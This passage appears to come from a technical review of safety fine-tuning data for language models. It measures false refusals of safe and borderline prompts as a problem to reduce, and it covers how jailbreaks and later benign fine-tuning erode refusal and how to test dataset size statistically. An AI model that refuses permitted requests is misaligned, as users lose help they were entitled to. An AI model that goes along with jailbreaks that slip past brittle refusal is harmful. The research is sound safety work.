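The gains on OR-Bench are probably the better guide, because the training prompts and FalseReject's test prompts came from the same process. Cautious partial answers also count as useful in these percentages, so they look better than the compliance rates of Kim and Kim, whose grader rejected such answers. Zhang and colleagues took the 90:10 ratio from earlier work and didn't compare it with others.

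In a separate test on reasoning models, the borderline examples improved safety. After training on 12,000 general reasoning examples, Llama-3-8B responded safely to only 17% of AdvBench prompts. When the training data also included 1,300 borderline examples with written reasoning, it responded safely to all of AdvBench and usefully to every borderline prompt. The added data contained no prompts that the model should refuse, so the model must have learned to respond safely from the answers' discussion of unsafe readings.

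Lu and colleagues saw a much smaller benefit from adding borderline prompts to supervised fine-tuning. They added XSTest's 250 safe prompts to the 21,000 training examples described earlier. On the four tests that share no prompts with XSTest, average compliance rose by about 5 points in one model and did not rise in the other two. The models still refused 16% to 26% of the XSTest prompts, although they had trained on answers to them. Those prompts made up just over 1% of the data, so failing on them would have added little to the overall loss.

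The same 250 prompts worked better in contrastive refinement, a separate stage before fine-tuning. This method works on the model's internal representations and needs only prompts.

1. It takes 250 borderline prompts and 500 harmful ones, and balances the two groups in each batch.
2. At a middle layer, it pulls the representations of prompts from the same group together and pushes those from different groups apart, with more force on pairs that are hard to separate.
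3. It keeps the later layers frozen during this stage.
4. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals and general instructions follows.

The aim is to reduce gradient similarity between the two groups, so that later refusals of harmful prompts spread less to borderline ones. Lu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that making the representations less similar lowers an upper bound on gradient similarity. The table compares the methods on the four tests outside XSTest.

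| Model | Compliance, no borderline prompts | Added to fine-tuning | Contrastive refinement | Safety with refinement (without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 78% | 88% | 81% (72%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 78% | 88% | 94% (95%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 82% | 92% | 91% (93%) |

The method lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 6 points on two question-answering tests, and graders preferred its responses to the ordinary model's only 46% of the time. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the contrastive stage gives the borderline prompts far more weight than 250 examples get among 21,250. Repeating those examples several times during fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap, but Lu and colleagues don't report trying it.

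False refusals also depend on how closely the safe prompts resemble the harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while answering other political questions. Training on about 40,000 refusals and no safe examples raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. In another comparison, they added 4,986 safe prompts to training data with 32,405 harmful prompts. The safe prompts matched harmful ones in topic but not in intent. False refusals on new prompts of this kind fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the matching harmful prompts fell from 92% to 88%.

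The refusal rate also varied with the source of the answers. With about 5,000 general safe prompts, the model refused 15% of XSTest's safe prompts when the answers came from an external dataset, and 5% when it had written them itself. The model's own answers had also passed an automatic check for refusals, so the improvement may not be due to authorship alone. Harmful responses increased slightly.

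Gupta and colleagues reached a similar result with far fewer examples. After training on jailbreak prompts alone, their Llama 3 8B models refused 74% to 84% of safe prompts written in the same style. Adding an equal number of such safe prompts, about 1,200, reduced the refusal rate to between 30% and 51%, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

Safe examples seem to help most with prompts like themselves. After training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples, the Llama model of Li and colleagues refused only 6% of XSTest's safe prompts but 49% of FalseReject's. They also built a dataset of 1,200 harmful and 1,200 borderline prompts, modelled on FalseReject's method. The model trained on that set refused 35% of XSTest's safe prompts and 11% of FalseReject's. Averaged over the five tests, the small dataset did about as well as WildJailbreak for Llama and much better for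 Qwen, with a false refusal rate of 16% instead of 28%.

The team with 1,000 harmful prompts could reasonably start with about 1,000 borderline prompts, in addition to general instructions. The studies by Gupta and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both used roughly equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts at about this scale. The borderline prompts should resemble the safe requests the team expects from its users. Responses to the harmful prompts should explain what is wrong with the specific request, preferably without a stock opening. If the team can collect only a few hundred borderline prompts, it could repeat them in training or try contrastive refinement, since adding 250 without repetition did very little.

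None of these studies shows where adding borderline prompts stops helping. Finding that point would take a learning curve that holds fixed the number of harmful prompts, the wording of the responses and the number of training steps. The studies also don't measure how false refusals change with the number of safe examples for KTO, BCO or the other losses that estimate a divergence. A researcher could start by reporting the loss separately on new harmful prompts and new safe prompts, which would show whether the safe part of the divergence is as poorly estimated as the calculation suggests.

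## Brittle refusal and the range of the examples

Training examples, whether safe or harmful, mostly help with prompts like themselves. A model can refuse nearly every harmful prompt that resembles its training data and still comply with others, in which case its refusal is brittle. Developers train models to resist known attacks, but attackers routinely devise new prompts that draw harmful responses even from new models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

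The convergence rates and the classification bound in the earlier sections depend on the assumption that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. They do not bound the error on prompts from any other distribution.

### Prompts from a different distribution

Suppose that 98% of a team's harmful training prompts contain a blunt word such as "kill" or "steal", and that the model learns to refuse exactly the prompts that contain such a word. It then misses 2% of new harmful prompts from the same distribution. If real users are less direct, and 40% of their harmful prompts contain none of these words, it misses 40% of those prompts. A test set split off from the training data would still give a miss rate of about 2%.

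The increase depends on how over-represented the missed prompts are among the new ones. Let p(x) be the probability of a prompt in the training distribution, q(x) its probability in the new one, and e(x) the chance that the model gets it wrong. The new error is the sum of q(x) × e(x), which is the same as the sum of (q(x)/p(x)) × p(x) × e(x). If q(x)/p(x) is never more than W, then

new error ≤ W × old error.

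In the example, the share of prompts without a blunt word rises from 2% to 40%, so W is 20 and the bound is 40%, which equals the model's actual error. If users send a kind of prompt that the training distribution never produces, W is infinite and the bound is useless. Collecting more prompts from the same source doesn't change W.

The ideal density ratio in compliance-refusal data does not depend on how common a prompt is, so such a shift does not change it. But the training loss depends only on the scores the model gives its training examples. Two scoring functions that give those examples the same scores have the same loss, even if one scores refusal higher on a new kind of prompt and the other scores compliance higher. Pretraining and the training method then determine which one the model learns.

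### The chance that the next prompt is of a new kind

Even without a shift, a random sample misses some kinds of harmful prompt. The outlier lemma gave the chance of missing one particular rare kind. A team would rather know the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds its dataset lacks.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next prompt will be of a kind the team has never seen. The estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once, divided by the number of prompts. If 60 kinds occur once among 1,000 prompts, the chance is about 6%. A prompt removed at random from the 1,000 has a 60 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new relative to the other 999. It is a fair stand-in for the next prompt because both are random draws from the same source. If another 30 kinds occur twice, the standard error of the estimate is about 1 percentage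 point.

Adding random prompts reduces the missing mass slowly when most kinds of prompt are rare. This would happen, for example, if there were 10,000 kinds and the second most common were half as common as the first, the third a third as common as the first, and so on.

| Prompts collected at random | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next is of a new kind | 41% | 18% | 2% |

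The 1,000 random prompts contain only about 510 different kinds. Collecting one prompt of each of the 1,000 most common kinds instead would reduce the chance to 24%. Random collection would need about 5,800 prompts to do the same. If one example is enough to teach a kind, the number of distinct kinds matters more than the number of examples.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Wang and colleagues sorted the harmful instructions for STAR-1 into eight broad categories. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would normally contain many from each, so the estimate would be close to zero. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds safety data from templates with slots for names of people, weapons, software and so on. In its two sets of harmful prompts, 57% and 62% of the filled slots use a name that occurs only once in its language. The set with the higher share is about twelve times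 as large as the other, with 3.67 million filled slots. If every name counted as a separate kind, even millions of examples would leave most future prompts unfamiliar. But a model that has learned to refuse to help with one piece of malware will probably refuse to help with another.

Li and colleagues use a finer measure than categories. They count the safety features that a prompt activates in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Their selection method repeatedly adds the prompt that contributes the most new safety features per word. Dividing by length keeps the method from favouring long jailbreak prompts, which activate more features simply because they are long.

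A team also has to apply the Good-Turing formula to the prompts before any cleaning. Removing near-duplicates makes common kinds of prompt appear only once, and a dataset with one prompt of each kind would give an estimate of 100%.

The missing mass equals the model's error only if the model learns every kind in the dataset and fails on every other kind. Two papers suggest that it would not fail on every unseen kind. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a model's representation of each harm category into a general signal, shared by all categories, and a remainder specific to that category. Both can indicate harm and trigger refusal, although the remainders' effect on refusal varied among the three models. A new kind of harmful prompt could therefore still activate the general signal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*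 (2026) concludes that different types of harm also share the mechanism that produces harmful text. In its experiments, a model is pruned using prompts from one category, excluding any that also belong to a second category, and then tested on the second.

### Varying the range at a fixed size

The most direct test of range is to fix the number of examples and vary the method of choosing them. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They chose the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or by taking those closest to the centre of each category. The table shows attack success on SALAD-Bench. The "refusals only" column also has equal numbers from each category, but includes only refusals of harmful instructions.

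| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced, refusals only | Most typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 28.6% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Balancing the categories lowered attack success by 4 points with 150 examples, about as much as adding 30 random examples would have. The uncertainty ranges for random and balanced selection overlap at every size, so even this small gain is doubtful. Keeping only refusals lowered attack success about as much as balancing did with 150 examples, and more than balancing did with 100.

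The last column fits the missing-mass argument better. Typical examples did better than random ones up to 150, but worse from 250 onwards. A small dataset may benefit from clear examples of each category, but a larger one of only typical examples lacks the unusual prompts that random selection would include. Each figure in that column comes from a single selection, though, so the crossover could be partly chance.

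Broad categories may be too coarse for this test. A random sample of 150 examples probably includes most harm categories already, so balancing the categories changes their proportions but adds few new ones. Topics may also have been too coarse a unit in the Egida experiments, where their number mattered less than the amount of data. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* used a finer unit, the individual techniques in 32 papers on attacks, and found that covering more techniques mattered more for resisting new attacks than adding data alone.

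Results for guard models, which check other models' behaviour, are mixed as well. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared guard models that were each trained with one extra type of failure to a single guard model trained on all the extra types except the one being tested. The more varied training reliably improved detection of scheming, but for several other types of failure it made little difference or made detection worse.

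Varied prompts may also add less than expected if the responses are nearly all alike. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) examined safety datasets with more than 100,000 refusals. It argues that this uniformity limits what more varied data can achieve, and recommends changing the training objective instead. An easier fix might be to replace stock refusals with specific rationales, as Kim and Kim did to reduce false refusals, though a drop in false refusals wouldn't show that refusal had become less brittle.

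A team limited to 1,000 harmful prompts should still choose 1,000 different kinds over ten versions each of 100 kinds. The arithmetic supports this more than the experiments do, because most of the experiments varied categories too broad to test it.

### Separation and resistance to attack

Missing mass predicts brittle refusal without using divergences. The divergence view also predicts that if training separates harmful from safe prompts inside the model, as the separation theorem suggests, models with more separation should be harder to attack.

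Haldar and colleagues tested this in 2025. The correlation between the Bhattacharyya distance and attack success on SALAD-Bench was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation with their overall robustness score was weaker, at 0.70. They described the distance as an indicator of resistance to jailbreaks in the abstract of the first version, and more broadly as an indicator of model safety in the conference version.

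In a second sample, from the 2026 paper, Haldar and colleagues report both measures for 22 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with a different loss. The correlation between distance and attack success on SALAD-Bench is about −0.75 across all 22 versions, −0.92 among the nine trained only on labelled responses, and −0.63 among the seven trained only with a reward model. Some pairs of models don't fit the pattern.

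| Training | Distance | SALAD-Bench attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, reward model only | 6.3 | 17% |
| Hellinger, reward model only | 6.4 | 70% |
| Reverse KL, hybrid | 16.7 | 5% |
| Total variation, hybrid | 18.0 | 30% |

The first two models have nearly the same distance, but attacks succeed four times as often on the second. The last has the largest distance of all 22 and is still much easier to attack than the third.

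These correlations compare losses at a fixed number of training examples, so they can't estimate how much separation another 1,000 examples would add. They also don't show whether more separation would help, because a loss that changes the model more strongly could increase both separation and resistance to attack, producing the same correlation. *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* offers better evidence of cause and effect, because it trains the model directly to increase the distance between harmful and safe prompts and reports that safety improves.

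However, a model can internally separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still comply with the harmful ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart using the internal activity of safety-trained models. It then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, usually 1,600 examples, and applied the same classifiers unchanged. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, yet the classifiers could still identify harmful prompts. This doesn't contradict the correlation, because the two groups of prompts may have moved closer together while remaining separable.

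None of these studies measures how far the learned density ratio is from the true one, so the link between estimation error and brittle refusal is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it using artificial data with a known true ratio. They would train models with the same loss on datasets of several sizes and check whether the error in the ratio predicts failures on kinds of prompts missing from the training data.

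### Keywords and training methods

A model may also be brittle because it has learned to react to single words, as happened to some extent in Kim and Kim's experiment with the word "shoot". When harmful prompts nearly always contain such words, more data from the same source won't remove the shortcut. Adding harmful prompts without the usual words and safe prompts that contain them would help.

What a model learns depends on the training method as well as the data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses with written reasoning, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad responses. The method changed how the models computed refusal internally. Training with reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models,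 while the other two methods gave more similar results. Models trained on the same prompts by different methods also had different weaknesses, although the study tested each type of attack with only 60 prompts.

These explanations predict different failures. If the main problem is that the data lacks some kinds of request, a model should fail on new topics even when the wording is plain. If the model has learned keywords, it should fail on familiar topics once the words change. If the training method matters most, two models trained on the same dataset by different methods should fail on different prompts. A single attack success rate can't distinguish these cases, so a team needs to know which prompts its model fails on before it decides what data to collect.

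### Later fine-tuning

Refusal can also weaken later, when a customer fine-tunes the model for another task. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested whether the original safety data affect how well refusal survives this. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on general instruction data and 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples either at random or for being the most or least similar to the later fine-tuning data, as measured by a model's internal representations. Then they fine-tuned each model on a harmless dataset, either Alpaca (general instructions) or SAMSum (chat summaries). The table shows the share of harmful responses afterwards.

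| Later data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48% | 56% | 45% |
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55% | 49% | 48% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39% | 37% | 36% |

Refusal held up better when the safety data were less like the later data. The test seems, from the percentages, to have had about 300 prompts, so most of these gaps are individually within the noise. The study also fine-tuned models on two small datasets that damage safety, and repeated everything with a 13-billion-parameter model. The direction of the gaps is more convincing than any single one, because the least similar safety data gave fewer harmful responses than the most similar in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of about 5 points.

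The paper's explanation is that refusal learned from a narrow set of examples is easier to overwrite when new training covers the same region of the model's representation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also connects durability to narrowness, but to the narrowness of the responses. Its theory predicts that how narrow the training data is affects how strongly a model rebounds. Its test pairs the same harmful prompts with one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, a model's own safe responses, or those responses rewritten in ten styles.

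A team rarely knows what data its customers will fine-tune on, so it can't choose safety data that differs from it. It can collect more safety data, which made a larger difference in this study than similarity did. Before later fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 7% of prompts when trained on 5,000 random safety examples and 3% when trained on all 7,774. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the figures were 41% and 32%. The gap grew from 4 points to 9, so more safety data may have a benefit that appears only after later fine-tuning, even if the learning curve looks flat when safety training ends.

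Customers can limit the damage by adding safety examples to their own training data. When such examples made up 3% of the Alpaca data, the model that had started with 1,000 random safety examples gave harmful responses to 31% of prompts instead of 56%.

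## Testing whether a given dataset is large enough

No published result gives a number of examples that is enough for every model, so a team has to test its own dataset. The basic method is to train the same model on larger and larger parts of the dataset and see whether its errors are still falling when training uses the full dataset.

1. Fix a target for each of the two errors before training.
2. Train on nested subsets, for example of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 examples, with several random seeds at each size.
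3. Measure harmful compliance, false refusals and performance on unfamiliar kinds of prompt separately.
4. Fit the curve error = c + a × n^(−b) to each measure, where n is the number of examples and c is the error floor.
5. Decide whether to buy more of the same data, change the mix, widen the range or stop.

### Targets and training runs

A team that picks its thresholds after seeing its results can always find one that its model passes, so it helps to set them beforehand. For example, the team might decide that the model may comply with at most 5% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of borderline ones. A single combined score can't replace these two targets. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on mathematics problems cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 95.5% to 81.0% and its refusals of safe ones from 19.8%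 to 7.3%. The difference between the two rates fell by only 2 points, so tracking only that difference would have missed most of the change.

In a nested design, the set of 1,024 examples includes the set of 256, and the set of 4,096 includes the set of 1,024. Each set should have the same proportions of harmful, borderline and general prompts, and the same mix of refusal wordings. Kang and colleagues kept the ratio of safe to harmful prompts at 2:1 at every size and drew their refusals from the same 20 stock phrases. Response lengths should match too. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on the same total number of tokens can perform very differently if one dataset has many short examples and the other has a few long ones.

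The team also has to choose whether to fix the number of passes over the data or the number of training steps. With three passes in batches of 64, the smallest subset, which has 256 examples, gets 12 steps and the largest gets 192, so the model trains 16 times as long on the largest. If every run has 192 steps instead, the model sees each of the 256 examples 48 times and may memorise them. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that its model couldn't tolerate more than 32 passes when the new data made up a large part of training. Either choice can affect the results, so the team should report which one it made. One extra run, on the 1,024 examples for 192 steps, would give a rough idea of how much of the improvement comes from the added steps.

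A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. Ideally, each seed also gets its own random chain of subsets, so that the results also reflect the variation from which examples the team drew. The group-balancing study drew new training data for each of five seeds, and its rate of harmful refusals had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.3 points. With five seeds at each of two sizes, the difference between the sizes would have a standard error of 1.1 to 2.7 points. The variation is probably smaller when the error is only a few percent, but one run per size still can't reliably show a 2-point improvement. If the dataset has only 4,096 examples, every seed uses the same ones at the largest size, so the results there will vary less than they should.

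Fifteen training runs may take less time than testing the resulting models. In the Egida experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 270 training runs took about 45 hours in total, while 1,048 safety evaluations took about 1,029 hours.

The team should set aside whole topics and styles of prompt before drawing any subsets. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on six broad topics and tested on three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. They also kept some of the most effective attack styles for the test set. Attack success varied much more between styles than between topics, so breaking down the results by style is more informative.

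A test for false refusals needs to include plain safe prompts as well as borderline ones. When Gupta and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on jailbreak prompts alone, it refused between 32% and 36% of plain safe prompts, up from 4.5%.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented.

| Number of examples | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, familiar prompts | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
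| Harmful compliance, unfamiliar prompts | 30% | 27% | 26% | 25.5% |
| False refusals, borderline prompts | 10% | 14% | 19% | none |

Because each subset is four times as large as the one before, the team can fit the curve by hand. Harmful compliance on familiar prompts drops by 4 points and then by 2. If each further fourfold increase also halves the drop, the next drops will be 1 point, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2 points. The floor is therefore 6% − 2%, or 4%. Because the drop halves with every fourfold increase, b is 1/2, and the full curve is 0.04 + 1.28 × n^(−1/2).

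According to this curve, reaching the 5% target takes 16,384 examples, or 12,288 more than the team has. Reaching 4.5% would take 65,536, and no amount of the same kind of data would be enough to reach 3%.

On unfamiliar prompts the drops are 3 points and 1 point, so the remaining drops add up to only half a point. To improve further on these prompts, the team needs new kinds of harmful prompt. False refusals are rising, so fitting a floor to them isn't useful, and the team needs a different mix of data to reduce them.

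A team that measured only familiar harmful prompts would probably have bought the 12,288 examples, and its model might then have refused even more safe prompts. A team with all three rows should first change the mix of examples and widen their range, then repeat the runs before deciding how many to buy. It can stop when the model meets every target by more than the test's uncertainty.

### How far to trust the fitted curve

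The formula has three unknowns, so it can exactly fit almost any three points that fall and flatten. A perfect fit to three points is therefore no evidence that the formula is right. The curve 0.48 × n^(−1/4), which has no floor, fits the same invented figures nearly as well.

| Number of examples | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a 4% floor | 12% | 8% | 6% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
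| Curve with no floor | 12% | 8.5% | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

With no floor, the 5% target takes about 8,500 examples instead of 16,384, and a 3% target becomes possible.

The fitted floor is also sensitive to noise. If the last measurement were 6.5% instead of 6%, the floor would be 5.6%. At 5.5% it would be 1.3%, and at 5% it would be −4%, which is impossible. A 6% rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the same model could easily produce any of these measurements. Adding subsets of 512 and 2,048 examples would help, as would a larger test set.

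Fine-tuning research since 2025 gives some support to a power law with a floor, though mostly for loss and not for refusal rates. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits such a law by varying the amount of data from one domain while holding the others constant. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* fits the same form to five dataset sizes and uses it only to interpolate between them. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), which studies models for satellite images, reports a good fit to three sizes but says intermediate sizes are needed to test the trend further.

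*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes power laws as local empirical models whose exponents can change between regimes. It also explains that the error forms a straight line on logarithmic axes only once its floor is subtracted. A plot of the raw error can therefore bend even if the error follows a power law.

Small subsets can also be misleading. *LENSLLM* (2025) finds that test loss in fine-tuning goes through a "pre-power" phase before it follows a power law. The rectified scaling law, which *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) applies to synthetic data, accounts for this by modeling the error as c + a / (D + n^b), where n is the number of examples and D, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already learned in pretraining. While n^b is much smaller than D, adding examples hardly changes the error, so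 a flat stretch from 256 to 1,024 examples could mean that the model has too little data to have started improving. Exponents from pretraining are a poor substitute for a team's own measurements, because limited, repeated data make fine-tuning behave quite differently (*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, 2026).

An uncertain fit may still lead to a stable decision. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to divide a set of labelled examples between two uses. Across repeated resamples of the data and training runs, the individual parameters varied substantially but the recommended division hardly moved. A team could resample its own seeds and test prompts in the same way and check whether the decision changes. If the floor could be anywhere between 1% and 5%, that uncertainty matters a great deal for a target of 3% but not for a target of 10%.

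A smooth curve will not predict a sudden jump in false refusals. In the Egida study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's false refusals were fairly stable when it was trained on the original set. After training on 50,000 examples from a broader mixture, it refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's safe prompts and 70% of the hard subset, as measured by keyword matching. The team should therefore measure false refusals again every time it buys data.

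### How many test prompts

If a model complies with 1% of harmful prompts, the chance of no failures in 300 independent prompts is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 prompts therefore bounds the compliance rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, and in general the bound is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and that bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. A model that complies with one harmful prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on a test the size of AdvBench.

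For rates well above zero, the earlier standard-error calculation applies. A false refusal rate of 20% on XSTest's 250 safe prompts has a 95% interval of about 15% to 25%. Halving the interval's width takes about 1,000 prompts.

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a test has no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. For no failures in 50 prompts, the Wilson interval goes up to about 7%. For five refusals among the 25 safe prompts of one XSTest type, it is 9% to 39%, so comparisons between types are mostly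 noise.

With 500 harmful prompts, a measured rate of 3% gives a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 4.9%. A team with a 5% limit would therefore need to measure about 3% or less to be confident that its model meets the limit.

Comparisons between subsets are more precise when every model answers the same test prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each prompt instead of comparing two averages. Suppose one model refuses 50 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and another refuses 38. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4 if the results are treated as independent. But if both models refuse 34 of the same prompts, they disagree on only 20, and the standard error falls to 1.8, so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

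A model may also respond differently to the same prompt each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A single response matched the majority label for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three matched it for 95%. For an average over many prompts, however, adding new prompts usually reduces the variance more than repeating the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, where prompt difficulty is spread evenly, taking four answers per prompt halves the variance, while using four times as many prompts would cut it by three quarters. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise, since this changes the behaviour being tested.

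### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations assume independent prompts. Suppose a 300-prompt test consists of 60 requests, each worded in five ways, and the model always treats the five versions alike. The test then contains only 60 independent prompts, so observing no failures bounds the failure rate at about 5% instead of 1%.

Real groups of prompts fall between full agreement and independence. Miller's clustered standard error grows with the correlation between results in the same group. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary standard error. The correction needs a fairly large number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests.

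Near-duplicates cause a worse problem when they fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, because testing the model on prompts it has practically seen inflates its score. The team should first group all versions of a request, then put each group entirely on one side. It should also check for overlap between public datasets. Egida's 2,949 requests include AdvBench's 520 prompts and 307 from HarmBench, another widely used test of harmful requests, so neither benchmark is an independent test for a model trained on all of Egida.

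### Grading the responses

Keyword matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but the group-balancing study reported in November 2026 that it undercounts refusals, which makes harmful compliance look too high and false refusals too low. The undercounting can also change the shape of the curve. If training on larger subsets makes the model's refusals more uniform, the matcher will catch more of them, and measured compliance will fall even if the model's decisions stay the same. Kim and Kim's rationale-only models are an extreme case, because their training responses omit the stock phrases that a matcher detects.

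*Beyond Shallow Alignment* found a problem with a common alternative, the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3. It usually reported fewer false refusals than keyword matching on fine-tuned Gemma models, but more on the base model (3.2% versus 0.4%). LlamaGuard-3 isn't well suited to counting refusals because it judges whether a response is harmful, and a polite refusal is as harmless as a helpful answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained to detect refusals may miss the ways a particular application's chatbot refuses.

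Kim and Kim checked automatic graders against human graders on 550 responses to safe prompts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. Their false refusal grader, a language model with a carefully written grading prompt, scored highest at 0.81. The classifier WildGuard scored 0.60, and their grader for harmful prompts scored 0.48. The human graders followed the same strict criteria as the false refusal grader, which probably raised its score.

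Harmful compliance seems harder to grade than false refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared graders from two model families and found that they agreed closely on false refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance. In the Egida study, human raters agreed only about 75% of the time.

A grader's mistakes can create a false error floor. Suppose a model really complies with 1% of harmful prompts, and the grader catches 90% of those cases but marks 3% of the safe responses as harmful. The measured rate is 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. The 4% floor in the worked example could therefore be almost entirely grading error, which new training data wouldn't lower. This is easy to check, since a 6% rate on 500 test prompts leaves only 30 flagged responses to read. The team should also use the same grader for every run and label a sample of responses by hand at each dataset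 size.

### The held-out loss and the estimated divergence

The held-out loss, the training loss computed on new examples, can reveal gradual changes that a yes-or-no count of refusals misses. If the model's probability of refusing a prompt rises from 60% to 90%, its most likely response is a refusal both before and after, but the loss falls.

Averaging the loss over tokens can hide a change in whether the model refuses, however. Suppose a refusal is 100 tokens long and the model's probability of starting it rises from 50% to 95%. The total loss falls by ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats, which is 0.0064 nats per token. There was a similar effect in the group-balancing study's results on computer code, where keywords made up less than 1% of the tokens. Two training methods had about the same held-out loss averaged over all tokens, but when each class of token had equal weight, one method's loss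 was 19% lower, mostly because of the keywords.

For models trained on stock refusals, the team could track the loss on the first few tokens alone. This works less well for rationales, which can begin in many ways. On AdvBench, Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token, which is close to zero when a model nearly always begins with the same word. It was 0.04 nats for their Llama model trained with refusal statements and 1.11 nats for the one trained on rationales alone.

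If the training loss estimates a divergence, the team can compute the estimate on held-out examples at each dataset size, separately for harmful and safe prompts. With BCO, for example, a held-out loss of about 1.39 on safe prompts means the model's scores separate wanted from unwanted responses no better than guessing.

A single estimate for the whole dataset is much less useful, because it can look good for a model that refuses everything. The ln N limit also applies to KL estimates, and it is 6.2 nats for 500 new unaligned examples.

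### From symptom to remedy

A flat curve can mean that the team has enough data, if the model meets its targets, or the wrong data, if it doesn't. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on 25% to 50% of the available attack prompts usually worked about as well as training on all of them. If the model still isn't safe enough at that point, choosing better examples may help. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 examples chosen from a set of 40,000 made models about as safe as the full set did.

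| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The error is still falling at the largest size | Too few examples | Buy more of the same, and use the fitted curve for a rough estimate of how many |
| The curve is flat but above the target | Grading errors, unsuitable examples, or subsets too small for improvement to have begun | Read the failures by hand and train once on the full dataset; if the error stays the same, change the examples |
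| False refusals rise with the amount of data | Too few borderline prompts, stock refusals, or a growing share of harmful prompts | Add borderline prompts, write specific rationales and keep the proportions fixed |
| Results vary widely between seeds | Small subsets that differ by chance, or unstable training | Run more seeds, then fix the data and vary only the training seed to find the source |
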